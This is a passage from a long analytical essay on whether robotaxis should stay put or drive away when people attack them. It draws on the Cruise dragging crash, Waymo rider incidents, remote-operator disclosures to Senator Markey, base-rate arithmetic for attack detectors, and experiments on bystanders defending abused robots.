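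Koopman concluded more broadly that a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He thought a short wait for remote staff was justified even if it held up traffic. He also suggested that public anger about stranded robotaxis might have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. If so, pressure to clear the road helped make the crash worse.

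In a similar but milder incident in May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). The car then began to move. It stopped without touching the rider again, and the rider had only minor injuries, but Zoox suspended its road operations and recalled the software in 270 vehicles, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

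Attacks put people in dangerous places around the vehicle. Someone may slip while holding the bumper, fall off the bonnet or crouch beside a wheel where the sensors can't see them well. An attacker may also have damaged the sensors needed to locate that person. The driving software has to handle all this while a frightened rider wants it to hurry.

The lesson of the crash applies most clearly when someone was beside the car a moment ago and the software has lost track of them. Because the woman was hidden under the bumper, the crash doesn't show that a robotaxi should never move near people it can see. These cars pass pedestrians in full view all day.

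A rule against moving near people would not have saved the woman on its own either, because the software didn't register that anyone was there. The rule should also treat a person who disappears beside the car as still there until the sensors show otherwise. According to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*, its cars may drive on to a safe place to stop, depending on the severity of the crash and other factors. The Cruise car was trying to do much the same.

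### How the rule has worked so far

None of the known attacks on occupied Waymos seriously injured a rider, and none of the accounts describes a car running over an attacker. The second fact is easy to overlook because attackers who walk away unhurt rarely make the news. A policy of driving away might have spared Watson a terrifying ten minutes, but it could also have killed the man holding the car's bumper.

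Some riders feel safer without a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson thought a driver might have panicked when the men on e-bikes surrounded him. The Washington Post spoke to four Waymo passengers who had been harassed or felt threatened, and all said their experiences with the company had generally been good. One, a restaurant server called Madelline, was riding at about 2 a.m. when two drivers blocked the junction ahead, shouting and throwing things out of their cars. Her Waymo waited instead of turning away, and she began to panic. She wanted more control over the route but still preferred Waymo to Uber or Lyft, whose drivers sometimes made her uncomfortable.

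Another passenger, Stephanie, had chosen Waymo because she wouldn't have to get into a car with "some strange man", but one night several young men in another car followed her and her sister, honking and shouting. She told the Post she would still ride during the day, but at night she might be safer with somebody else in the car.

Four people are too few to show what most riders think, and reporters may have a harder time finding people who have given up on robotaxis altogether. Feeling safe also doesn't mean that riders are safe. A proper test would compare robotaxis with taxis on the same streets at the same hours, and would have to count the people taxi drivers hit while escaping, the passengers they rescued, and the drivers who were attacked.

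### Where it could fail

The most obvious weakness is the glass, which broke in Watson's case. An attacker who can break a window can soon reach a rider. Defenders of staying put can reply that a broken window is not a serious injury, and that moving the car becomes more dangerous as an attack gets worse, because people are more likely to be on or against it. They can also ask for stronger side windows, which would delay an attacker without endangering anyone outside. But the case for waiting depends on the cabin protecting the rider. Once an attacker can reach inside, staying may be as dangerous for the rider as moving would be for the attacker, and the rider has done nothing to create that danger.

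Fire can make the cabin more dangerous than the street. On 4 July 2026, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and another Waymo caught fire after driving over fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Nobody was hurt and neither incident was an attack, but a firework thrown into a cabin had already burned the empty car in Chinatown.

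Riders can open the doors themselves, so a rule that keeps a burning car still doesn't trap them inside. They can also get out more easily when the car isn't moving, and driving a burning car through a crowd would put more people at risk. These are good reasons for the car to stay put, but the riders still have to choose between staying in the smoke and getting out near the attacker.

Help may also come too late. The rider who saw a man with a knife at his window, whom the Post calls Elliot, said the encounter was over before he had time to call anyone. A reader commenting on The Autopian's article put San Francisco's average response time for life-threatening emergencies at nine minutes, without giving a source. If that is about right, the police would typically arrive after an attack like Fulop's had ended, and only shortly before the end of one like Watson's.

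A stationary car at least gives the police somewhere to go. When Stephanie called 911 during the chase, the dispatcher told her they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. Stopping would have solved that but also let the men catch up with her. Her case shows that staying put works better against someone on foot who is already at the door than against someone in pursuit.

The cameras are supposed to help if the police miss the attacker, but this part of the rule has worked poorly for riders. Waymo refused to give Stephanie its video, which she hoped showed the other car's number plate. It refused Watson too, and San Francisco police couldn't seek a warrant for his footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges, according to Barmann. Teicher said the company answers lawful requests from investigators and takes legal action when appropriate. Waymo has good privacy reasons not to hand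 street footage to anyone who asks. But it could protect bystanders' privacy and still help victims by keeping the recording of every reported attack and sending it straight to the police.

The hardest objection to answer is that a worse attack may come. Roughly ten of the attacks described so far involved riders, which is a very small sample. Suppose that each attack had a probability p of seriously injuring someone inside, independently of the others. The chance of ten attacks without a serious injury would be

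(1 − p)¹⁰

If one attack in five caused a serious injury, the chance of seeing none in ten attacks would still be about 11%, so ten good outcomes are weak evidence that the risk is low. The true figure is probably well below one in five, because a serious injury would almost certainly have made the news, while many harmless attacks did not. But ten attacks by people who shouted, climbed or hammered are little guide to what someone with a gun would do. The mix of attackers may also change if they learn that the car will always wait.

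Defenders can fairly answer that every rule sometimes fails, including a rule that the car should drive away. Their argument that attacks are rare is weaker. Teicher called harassment of riders "extremely rare", but Koopman notes that Cruise's chief executive used the same words about the dragging. According to the company's investigators, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before that night without injuring a pedestrian. When staff discussed whether the car should have kept track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, some used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Waymo could avoid Cruise's mistake by deciding now what its cars and staff should do when the glass breaks or the attacker has a gun.

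## The case for moving away from an attacker

A taxi driver can drive away when somebody hammers on the windows. The New York Times, in an account of Doug Fulop's ride that The Star reprinted, assumed that a taxi driver would have done so. Fulop thinks a robotaxi company owes its riders the same. "As passengers, we deserve more safety than that," he said. According to TechSpot, the rider known as Elliot, who saw a knife at his window, also wished his car had reacted faster.

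Phil Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is also "the captain of the ship", responsible for anything that happens to it. We expect a taxi driver to stop for a sick passenger and to get away from a man with a knife, even if that means driving over a kerb. Koopman asks who the captain is when a company replaces the driver with software that can only handle traffic, and in Fulop's car there was no captain.

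Marron and colleagues include "When sensing danger, get away" among the general rules they proposed for machines. They illustrate it with a television picture of Japanese motorists making U-turns to escape the 2011 tsunami. Few of those drivers can have practised for a tsunami, but they knew what to do. Their case is easier than an attack, though, because a vehicle fleeing an attacker could injure that person.

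The case for moving is sound if leaving is sometimes safer than staying, counting everyone who might get hurt, and if somebody can recognise those occasions in time. It doesn't depend on showing that robotaxis should copy human drivers, who are not always good rescuers and whom attackers can also hurt. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* reports that Luddites attacked a steam carriage travelling from London to Bath in 1829 and wounded its stoker.

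### From the horn to the bumper

Sounding the horn is the mildest response, and Sherman Watson had no way to do even that. A horn may startle an attacker, and it warns everyone else that the car is about to move, so it makes sense as the first step of any escape.

The next option is to reverse into clear space. On 17 November 2026 a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego. While the warning lights flashed and the barriers were down, it backed through a barrier to get off the tracks, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The car should not have stopped there, but it was right to break a barrier to avoid a train. Amina Green's Waymo could have backed away from the two men who stood in front of it in 2024 without breaking anything, if the street behind it was empty.

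Reversing has limits as an escape. At 5 mph a car backs up 10 metres in about four and a half seconds. An attacker walking after it covers about 6 metres in that time, but one who runs can easily keep up, so the car would soon have to turn round and drive off. If it steers while reversing, its front end swings out and can hit someone standing beside it.

An attacker can also block the clear space, as the men on e-bikes did to Anders Sorman-Nilsson and the Denver egg-thrower does with his cones. Tangermann explains that Waymo's software treats cones as marking places the car must not enter. A human driver in danger would drive over a cone without hesitating. A robotaxi could reasonably do the same once a person had confirmed an attack, but near roadworks the software should never make that decision alone.

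Drivers caught in a crowd after a football match often creep forward at walking pace until people step aside. Everyone can see the car coming, and usually nobody gets hurt. But the driver means to stop if someone doesn't move, and an attacker who guesses this can block the car by standing still. Creeping forward is also dangerous if someone has fallen where the sensors can't see them, as the Cruise crash showed.

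The most severe option is to accept contact and push past a person, which may well be illegal. A slow collision isn't always serious. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a pedestrian who came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the pedestrian, who stood up immediately and walked to the pavement. This is only mildly reassuring, because that car was trying to stop, while an escaping car keeps pushing and may run over anyone it knocks down.

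Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked*, a consultancy's blog post about the Los Angeles fires of June 2025, proposes a "Danger Escape Mode" that would let a car get away without contact. The car could make a multi-point turn, mount a kerb or commit a minor traffic offence, but engineers would never program it to harm anyone. Aragon presents no tests. The proposal makes more sense for Watson's car than for the cars that burned in Los Angeles, because their riders had already left, which weakens the argument for putting people outside at risk.

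Watson might have avoided the attack if his car had just driven off sooner. The San Francisco Chronicle's story, as excerpted by the AI Incident Database, begins with the car pulling up to a red light on an empty road while a silhouette approaches in the dark. An uneasy driver could have crossed on red, which is an offence but not very dangerous on an empty road. A few seconds later, a man was holding the bumper. Escape is easiest before anyone touches the car, but at that point Watson had seen only a person walking towards him at night, and most pedestrians a robotaxi encounters after dark look like that.

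### Who could order the car to move

The order to move could come from the software, the rider, a remote worker or a police officer at the scene. When the Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance, an officer got out and talked to the company through the car's speaker system, and the car drove away after at least a minute, Axios reported. That would have been too slow for Elliot, but the attacks on Sorman-Nilsson, Fulop and Watson lasted between five and ten minutes, so an order that slow could still have come in time for them.

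Companies differ on whether a remote worker can move a car. On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American developers what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote workers at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can offer advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro gave much the same answer.

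Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for its 3,000 cars, roughly half of them in the Philippines. They usually answer a car's question within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says they don't watch the cars continuously. They might therefore not notice an attack until the car or the rider asked for help.

The exception is a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. According to the reply from Waymo's Ryan McNamara, nobody had used the tool outside training by 17 February 2026. It would be a poor way to escape an attacker, who could walk alongside the car, and it cannot move the car backwards.

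Tesla allows much more. Karen Steakley wrote in Tesla's reply that its remote staff can take direct control as a last resort. The car must be at or near a standstill when they take over, but they can then drive it at up to 10 mph, which is faster than most people can run for long. They can also move it a short way forwards or backwards. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without sending someone to fetch it, but did not tell Markey whether an attack would justify taking control. It said the car checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands, and may withhold some functions depending on the situation. Those checks might well stop a worker from driving off with someone standing beside the car.

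| Company | Can remote staff drive? | What else they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Answer the car's questions, suggest a path | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Nudge the car, change its destination, lock or unlock doors | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Up to 333 ms |
| Motional | No | Approve or suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
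| May Mobility | No | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | No | Give limited guidance that the car can override | 200 ms |
| Aurora | No | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the main source here on delays, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. A remote worker may still see a clear gap beside the bumper after somebody has stepped into it. This is a good reason for the low speed limits, and for letting the car's own sensors override the worker on braking.

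That safeguard isn't perfect. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information. None of the seven companies would say how often their staff step in. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

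Remote driving also gives hackers a target. Fortune's *San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (2026) notes that every connection and sensor on a robotaxi adds to its "attack surface", the set of points where an intruder might get in. Aurora argues that nobody inside or outside the company can drive its trucks remotely, because it never built the controls. Tesla relies on encryption and requires staff to verify their identity with a hardware device. Aurora's protection is stronger, but it also means staff can't remotely drive a truck away from an attacker.

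Koopman doubts that ordinary call-centre workers could react in time, even if they had full control of the car. He suggested to Gazetteer SF that a small team of highly skilled crisis specialists with authority to drive the car in an emergency might do better. Waymo already has a similar team, its Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced remote workers, who deal with collisions, police and distressed riders. But apart from the 2 mph tool, they have no more control over the car than other remote workers.

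A crisis team would rarely deal with a real attack. In February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week. At one attack in 750,000 trips, the higher of the rough rates given earlier, the whole team would see one about once a fortnight. A few people on each shift could probably cover the fleet, but they would have to learn almost everything from simulations. Koopman also pointed out that the industry hasn't settled who would be responsible for the team's actions. Insurers know how to handle a pedestrian's broken leg, but a rider's personal safety is much less clear-cut.

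Remote specialists may not need to steer a car themselves to get it away from an attacker. They can judge better than software whether a person at the window means harm, and they can leave it to the car to measure the space around it, which it can do better than they can and without a delay. Waymo's cars already work this way in ordinary traffic. In one of the company's examples, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested route, then backed up to make room and rejoined the road. During an attack, a specialist could tell the car to leave, and the car could go as soon as it found a path with nobody in it.

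### Can software recognise an attacker?

If software could reliably tell that someone was attacking, the car could leave without waiting for anyone. Aragon suggests watching for several people approaching in a hostile way, thrown objects and attempts to break in. These signs vary in reliability. Someone trying the door handle may be a customer at the wrong car, and someone knocking on the glass may want to warn the rider about a flat tyre. A shattered window is much better evidence, but by then the car has lost its best chance to leave.

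Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told The Washington Post that robotaxis follow traffic rules well but struggle to interpret subtle human behaviour, according to TechSpot. People misread behaviour too, and some have called 911 about robotaxi riders who were only asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who recalls riding home from a birthday party when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. Software will sometimes make similar mistakes, such as treating a loud person as a violent one.

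Even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that robotaxis have 1,000,000 close encounters with people outside and that 10 of them are attacks. That makes attacks 75 times as common as in the previous section's estimate, which favours the detector. Suppose also that it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless encounters. Then

attackers flagged = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

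innocent people flagged = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one in 100 of the detector's flags is correct. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would change almost nothing, because nearly all the errors are false alarms from the huge number of harmless encounters. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

A detector this good could still be useful if it only alerted a human to check the scene. At ten close encounters a trip, Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips would produce about 4,000 alerts a week, or 24 an hour. If each took a minute to check, they would take up less than half of one person's time. The alerts would also help riders who were asleep or too frightened to find the right button.

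### Checking a rider's alarm

A rider who calls for help gives the company much better evidence than a detector does, because riders don't call about most of the people who walk past. Suppose that riders raise 100 alarms and 10 of them concern real attacks. A remote worker looks through the cameras each time, recognises 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the others:

real attacks confirmed = 10 × 0.90 = 9

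false alarms confirmed = 90 × 0.01 ≈ 1

In this example, about ten in eleven of the worker's confirmations are right, even though the worker misses more attacks than the detector and has ten times its false-alarm rate. The confirmations are far more reliable than the detector's flags because one in ten of the alarms the worker checks is real, while only one in 100,000 of the encounters the detector checks is an attack. If the same worker checked the detector's flags instead, they would confirm about 10 innocent people for every 9 attackers.

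The cameras make this kind of check practical. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that when Amina Green called Waymo about the men in front of her car, the operator had already seen them. Green still felt "powerless" because no action followed. TechSpot reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects the solution to involve both better sensing and better coordination with remote teams.

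The assumed 1% is probably optimistic, however. A worker may be frightened by the same things as the rider, such as a man shouting with his face against the glass. If workers wrongly confirmed 10% of false alarms, they would identify nine innocent people as attackers along with the nine real ones. Riders might also be wrong more often than assumed. If only one alarm in 100 were real, about half of the confirmations would be mistaken even if workers wrongly confirmed only 1% of false alarms. Nobody has published figures for any of this. Waymo could work them out from its support calls, and should do so before letting its cars move in response to alarms.

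Some riders will lie about being in danger. A drunk passenger might do it to scare a pedestrian, and a protester might do it to drive a car into a march. Riders can also be dangerous themselves. In September 2026, Waymo called the police after noticing two passengers handling an assault rifle in one of its cars (Landymore, 2026, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*). If those passengers had pressed an alarm button because a passer-by was shouting at them, the passer-by might have needed protection from them.

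Lying does more damage than honest mistakes because a liar can arrange what the worker sees. Suppose five of the 90 false alarms are staged, perhaps with a friend pretending to attack the car, and they fool the worker half the time. The worker would then confirm about 3.4 false alarms instead of 0.9, and the share of correct confirmations would fall from 91% to 73%. The company could use accounts, payment details and video to ban or report people who did this, but only afterwards.

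A better protection is to limit what someone can achieve by lying about an attack. If a confirmed alarm only lets the car back away or drive off through empty space, the lie leads to a short trip and perhaps an embarrassing video. If the alarm lets the car push through people, a liar could use the car to hurt them. A car that can only use clear space could therefore act on fairly weak evidence, while one allowed to touch people would need near certainty.

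### Weighing injuries inside and outside

These comparisons all follow from one rule: the car should move only if the injury it can expect to prevent inside is greater than the injury it can expect to cause outside. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let s be the chance that, in a real attack, staying leads to a serious injury inside that moving would have prevented, and let h be the chance that moving seriously injures someone outside. If every serious injury counts the same, the car should move when

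p · s > h

The values of s and h in the next table are guesses chosen to show how the rule works. The values of p come from the results above and are 1% for a flag from the software alone and 91% for a rider's alarm that a worker has confirmed. The last three columns assume that the chance of seriously injuring someone is 0.1% when reversing into clear space, 5% when creeping forward with a person at the bumper, and 50% when pushing past someone.

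| Situation | s | p · s | Reverse | Creep | Push past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag only, windows whole | 5% | 0.05% | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Confirmed alarm, windows whole | 5% | 4.5% | Move | Stay, narrowly | Stay |
| Confirmed alarm, window broken | 20% | 18% | Move | Move | Stay |
| Confirmed alarm, window broken, attacker armed | 60% | 55% | Move | Move | Move, narrowly |

If only the software has flagged an attack, the car shouldn't even reverse, because the benefit is so unlikely that a one-in-1,000 chance of hurting someone outweighs it. A confirmed alarm justifies reversing, even if s is well below 5%. The record of roughly ten attacks on occupied cars, none of which caused a serious injury, is consistent with an s of 5% but fits 1% better. At 1%, reversing after a confirmed alarm would still have a benefit of 0.9%, nine times the risk of backing up.

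Blocked sensors could change this conclusion. If paint on the rear cameras raised the risk of reversing from 0.1% to 1%, the car should stay when s is 1% but could still leave when s is 5%. So a car needs to check how well its sensors are working before it decides that the space behind it is clear.

The answers for creeping and pushing past are much less certain. Creeping while the windows are intact loses by half a percentage point, and pushing past an armed man wins by five points. Both margins are tiny, and they come from guesses at probabilities that nobody knows to within a factor of two. Unlike a wall, a person moves, and a man who jumps aside in one attack may stumble in the next. Margins this small don't justify programming a car to push people aside.

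The number of people at risk also matters. Fulop's car had three riders inside and one attacker beside it, so leaving might have prevented up to three injuries. In the 2024 Chinatown attack, any rider would have been alone in the car, with a dozen attackers and a street full of onlookers outside. Crowds frighten riders most but also make moving most dangerous, so the rule has to add up the risks to everyone inside and outside the car.

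As an attack goes on, s rises because the glass may break, but h may also rise if the attacker climbs onto the bonnet or his friends gather round. The car should therefore keep checking every direction for a clear path and take the first good one, instead of waiting for the attacker to leave.

### Should an attacker's injury count for less?

The rule so far treats the attacker and the rider alike, and many people will find that unfair. The attacker created the danger and can end it by stepping back, but the rider has no way to end it. Someone who tries to kill three strangers seems to have a weaker claim to protection than the strangers do.

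To see what difference this makes, give an attacker's injury a weight w between 0 and 1. An innocent person mistaken for an attacker still has the full weight of 1, so the condition for moving becomes

p · s > h · (p · w + 1 − p)

If an attacker's injury counts half as much as anyone else's, creeping forward on a confirmed alarm while the windows are intact becomes worthwhile, because the weighted risk falls from 5% to about 2.7%, below the 4.5% benefit. If only the software has flagged the person, the discount makes almost no difference, because 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. Even if an attacker's injury counted for nothing, pushing past someone on a confirmed alarm while the windows are intact would only break even, because the one-in-eleven chance of hitting an innocent person would cancel the whole benefit.

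So the discount matters mostly in the middle cases, where the windows are holding and the person outside is shouting, banging or standing in the way. He has also done least to deserve a discount in these cases. He may be drunk or mentally ill, or he may be trying to free someone he thinks is trapped. The moral argument for a discount is much stronger when an armed man has broken the window, but the rule already favours leaving then without one. It seems better to count everybody's injuries equally and use s to account for the seriousness of the threat.

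A company might instead give more weight to its own riders' safety because they are its customers. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, raised nearly the opposite question, whether an automated vehicle should accept a small risk to its passengers to spare other road users an equal or greater one. Staying put during an attack does roughly this without asking the passengers. That is easy to defend while the risk to them is small, but much harder once an attacker has broken a window.

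Preventing more injuries than it causes may not be enough to justify an escape rule. Koopman and Widen criticise the "tyranny of a narrow net-risk metric approach" and argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. An escape rule that reduced injuries overall could still fail their test if it mostly hurt people who live on the street and spend their nights near stopped cars. Koopman has also proposed that a computer driver owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, according to AutoVision News.

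The Autopian argues that the public, rather than the companies, should decide how much danger justifies moving. Companies have a reason to prefer waiting, because people will more readily blame Waymo if its car runs over a man than if an attacker injures a rider. That may explain why the present policy treats backing into an empty street much like driving through a crowd.

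## The case for preventing attacks by deterrence or consent

A car has to choose between waiting and leaving only once an attack has begun. Some people would rather focus on preventing attacks, but they disagree about why people attack. Supporters of deterrence think attackers expect to get away with it, and favour cameras, alarms, arrests and claims for damages. Supporters of consent think many attackers object to machines being put on their streets without their agreement. They want companies to win residents' agreement first and stay away from places that refuse.

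Robot designers have also tried the more modest approach of changing how the machine behaves before an attack gets serious. They have run the best experiments, though mostly with children and toy robots.

### Cameras, arrests and damages

Cameras can be very good at catching attackers. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) alleges that one man slashed Waymo tyres on 17 occasions over three days in June 2024, and that the cars filmed him every time. He pleaded not guilty. KQED reported that some of the cars had passengers, and that Waymo said it was also trying to recover its losses.

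If the allegations are true, the cameras recorded excellent evidence against him but didn't deter him, since he carried on in front of them for three days. An arrest can still protect the cars by taking an attacker off the street. But doing so prevents only his own attacks, and deterrence is supposed to prevent attacks by people the police never meet.

The man accused of caving in an occupied Waymo's windscreen in August 2025 is an even harder case. Prosecutors charged him over four incidents, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). On 4 July he allegedly dived onto a car's bonnet and put a traffic cone on its roof sensors. On 29 July he allegedly damaged two cars within half an hour, and the alleged windscreen attack came 13 days later. SFist (2025) reports that he beat that car with his belt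 and already had a long criminal record.

Prosecutors also alleged that he did this while on release in other felony cases, one of which involved a damaged Waymo. If so, an earlier prosecution had failed to stop him. Someone who shouts incoherently while stamping on a windscreen in mid-afternoon probably isn't considering his chances of conviction. The District Attorney's office said it would ask the court to hold him until trial. When Barmann recalled the case in July 2026, he mentioned the arrest and charges but no verdict, and there seems to be no public report of how the case ended.

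Crowds are also hard to deter, because each person in them may expect to get away with it. About a dozen people took part in the attack that burned a Waymo in Chinatown in 2024. Police identified a 14-year-old suspect, and prosecutors filed charges, according to KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*. If he was the only one they found, everyone else who took part escaped punishment.

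Video doesn't always identify even a lone offender. In January 2026 a burglar broke into a yoga studio in San Francisco's Marina District and left in a camera-equipped Waymo. Police still had no suspect about six months later, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

Footage is also useless as a deterrent if nobody acts on it. Sherman Watson was riding in a Waymo when its windscreen was shattered in an attack. Waymo refused his request for the video because, Barmann reports, it saw no proper legal justification. The police couldn't seek a warrant either unless Waymo, as the car's owner, wanted to press charges.

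Waymo may have had good reasons not to pursue the case, such as wanting to spare its rider publicity or believing that the police would never find the two men. But a company that relies on cameras to protect its riders should promise to support a prosecution whenever an attacked rider wants one. Otherwise an attacker faces a stronger response for slashing a tyre on an empty car than for terrifying a rider.

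The strongest objection to cameras is that they can discourage people from protesting legally, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The Los Angeles crowds that burned Waymos in June 2025 were protesting against immigration raids. Most people at a protest don't burn anything, but someone marching past a parked robotaxi might reasonably wonder who will see the video, and might stay at home next time.

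Cameras may even provoke attacks. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of robotic rubbish bins, describes a man who followed one of the robots, pointed it out to passers-by, demanded to know who was responsible for it and then pulled it over. The researchers assumed that he associated the robot with surveillance, but motor noise drowned out much of what he said. If they were right, a sign reading "you are being recorded" would have made things worse.

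A company could reduce both problems by quickly deleting all video except footage of reported attacks. It would lose some evidence of attacks that people report late, but that loss seems acceptable.

### Measuring whether deterrence works

No company has published figures showing that cameras, alarms or prosecutions reduced attacks on its machines. In 2019 a Knightscope executive wouldn't say how many of the company's security robots had suffered serious damage, because he was afraid that any number might inspire more attacks. "I don't want to challenge people," he said, in a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Should We Be Allowed To Kick Robots?*

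That fear isn't silly, but it leaves the companies asking everyone to trust a method they haven't tested. Delivery robot companies could test it fairly easily. Suppose a company fits alarms to a random half of its robots, and that people interfere with 1% of trips, the upper limit Serve gave. Over 100,000 trips, the robots without alarms would have about 500 incidents. If the alarms prevented a fifth of incidents, the other robots would have about 400. Chance alone would typically make the difference between the two groups vary by around

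√(500 + 400) = 30

A gap of 100 is more than three times that, so the company could be fairly confident that the alarms worked. It would need more trips if a few people caused many of the incidents, because any one of them could distort the result.

Waymo couldn't do the same for attacks on riders. About ten cases are known, so a measure that prevented a fifth of them might reduce five attacks to four, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. But Waymo could count the much more common minor incidents, such as people climbing on cars or covering their sensors, and see whether those fell after a well-publicised arrest.

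### A robot that moves towards adults

The best evidence that any measure has reduced attacks comes from a shopping centre in Osaka. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around the building. If somebody blocked its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it turned round and went in the other direction.

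Groups of children soon began to block the robot on purpose. Some then insulted, kicked and punched it, and a couple of times a child hit the robot's head with a bottle. The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse happened, and combined it with a computer simulation of pedestrians. Most of the abuse happened when several children were together and no adults were nearby.

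They then programmed the robot to act on the model. When it meets people, it estimates the probability of abuse from how long the encounter has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough test of who is a child. If the probability is too high, the robot changes course towards a taller person or a busier area, where an adult is more likely to step in.

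Brščić and colleagues found that the robot suffered less abuse in the real shopping centre when it used this method. The robot didn't need to work out what each child intended, and a false alarm led only to a short detour. The main drawback, which two of the researchers later acknowledged in Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, is that a robot that is running away has stopped doing its job. Children who wanted to annoy a delivery robot could presumably keep chasing it away from its customer.

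The method also depends heavily on who the attackers are. The people who kicked over a delivery robot in Philadelphia at midnight were probably taller than 1.4 metres, so a robot using this method might have moved towards them for protection. Many wheelchair users sit below that height, and a robot that treated them as children might needlessly move away from them. For a robotaxi, heading towards a crowd would often be the worst choice, since crowds have carried out most of the arson attacks on robotaxis.

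The useful part of the idea is to change the circumstances before anyone does anything wrong. For instance, a delivery company could learn which corners tend to have trouble after the bars close and send its robots along a different street. The company doesn't have to accuse anybody, and the detour delays each robot by only a minute or two.

### Getting witnesses to help

Moving towards adults helps only if the adults do something. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 48 people and Cozmo, a toy robot small enough to sit on a table. Each participant learned Braille letters alongside a young man who was secretly working for the researchers. When he got answers wrong, he insulted the robot, and later lifted it, shook it and knocked it over.

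The robot either ignored him, acted sad and then angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds. The researchers also varied whether the robot seemed to care about people's answers, which made six versions of the experiment with eight participants in each.

Forty-five of the 48 participants stood the robot up again, 38 of them in front of the man who had knocked it over. Twenty-seven made a comment that discouraged the abuse, such as "You probably shouldn't do that," but nobody directly told him to stop.

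Participants were more distressed when the robot shut down (5.7 on a seven-point scale) than when it acted sad or angry (4.5). Tan and colleagues therefore thought shutting down was probably the most effective way to motivate people to help. Their results support that only weakly, because the robot's response had no significant effect on how many people helped. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

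Some participants helped for reasons other than sympathy. They wanted a tidy table or a working robot, and one explained, "I don't have robot repair money." This is encouraging for delivery companies, because a passer-by who just wants the pavement clear may set a fallen robot upright without feeling sorry for it.

Joe Connolly, Vázquez and colleagues (2020) then tried adding robot witnesses, in an experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* One participant, one undercover researcher and three Cozmo robots built structures from blocks. The researcher insulted, shook and threw one robot, which looked sad and shut down for ten seconds each time. The other two robots ignored this in some sessions, and in others turned towards the mistreated robot and acted sad.

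Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots acted sad, but they didn't report more empathy for the victim or think the abuse was worse. When the robots acted sad, the researcher also pointed out that they "looked sad for him", and that remark, rather than the robots' behavior, may have prompted people to step in.

In an early version of the experiment, the robot was programmed to wreck something the two people had built, and one participant joined in and mildly mistreated the robot. The researchers then changed the script so that the robot made less serious mistakes. Delivery robots also make serious mistakes, and a pedestrian who has just seen one smash a bus shelter may be slow to defend it.

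Witnesses on a street may also be in danger, whereas Tan and colleagues note that their participants were not. A person who sees two men smashing a Waymo's windscreen at night would be wise to call the police from a distance. Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, also found that people were less willing to intervene for a robot than for a human. A robot's pleas don't necessarily stop the attacker either. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) mentions a man in Moscow who hit a robot with a baseball bat while it called for help.

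### Anger and faces

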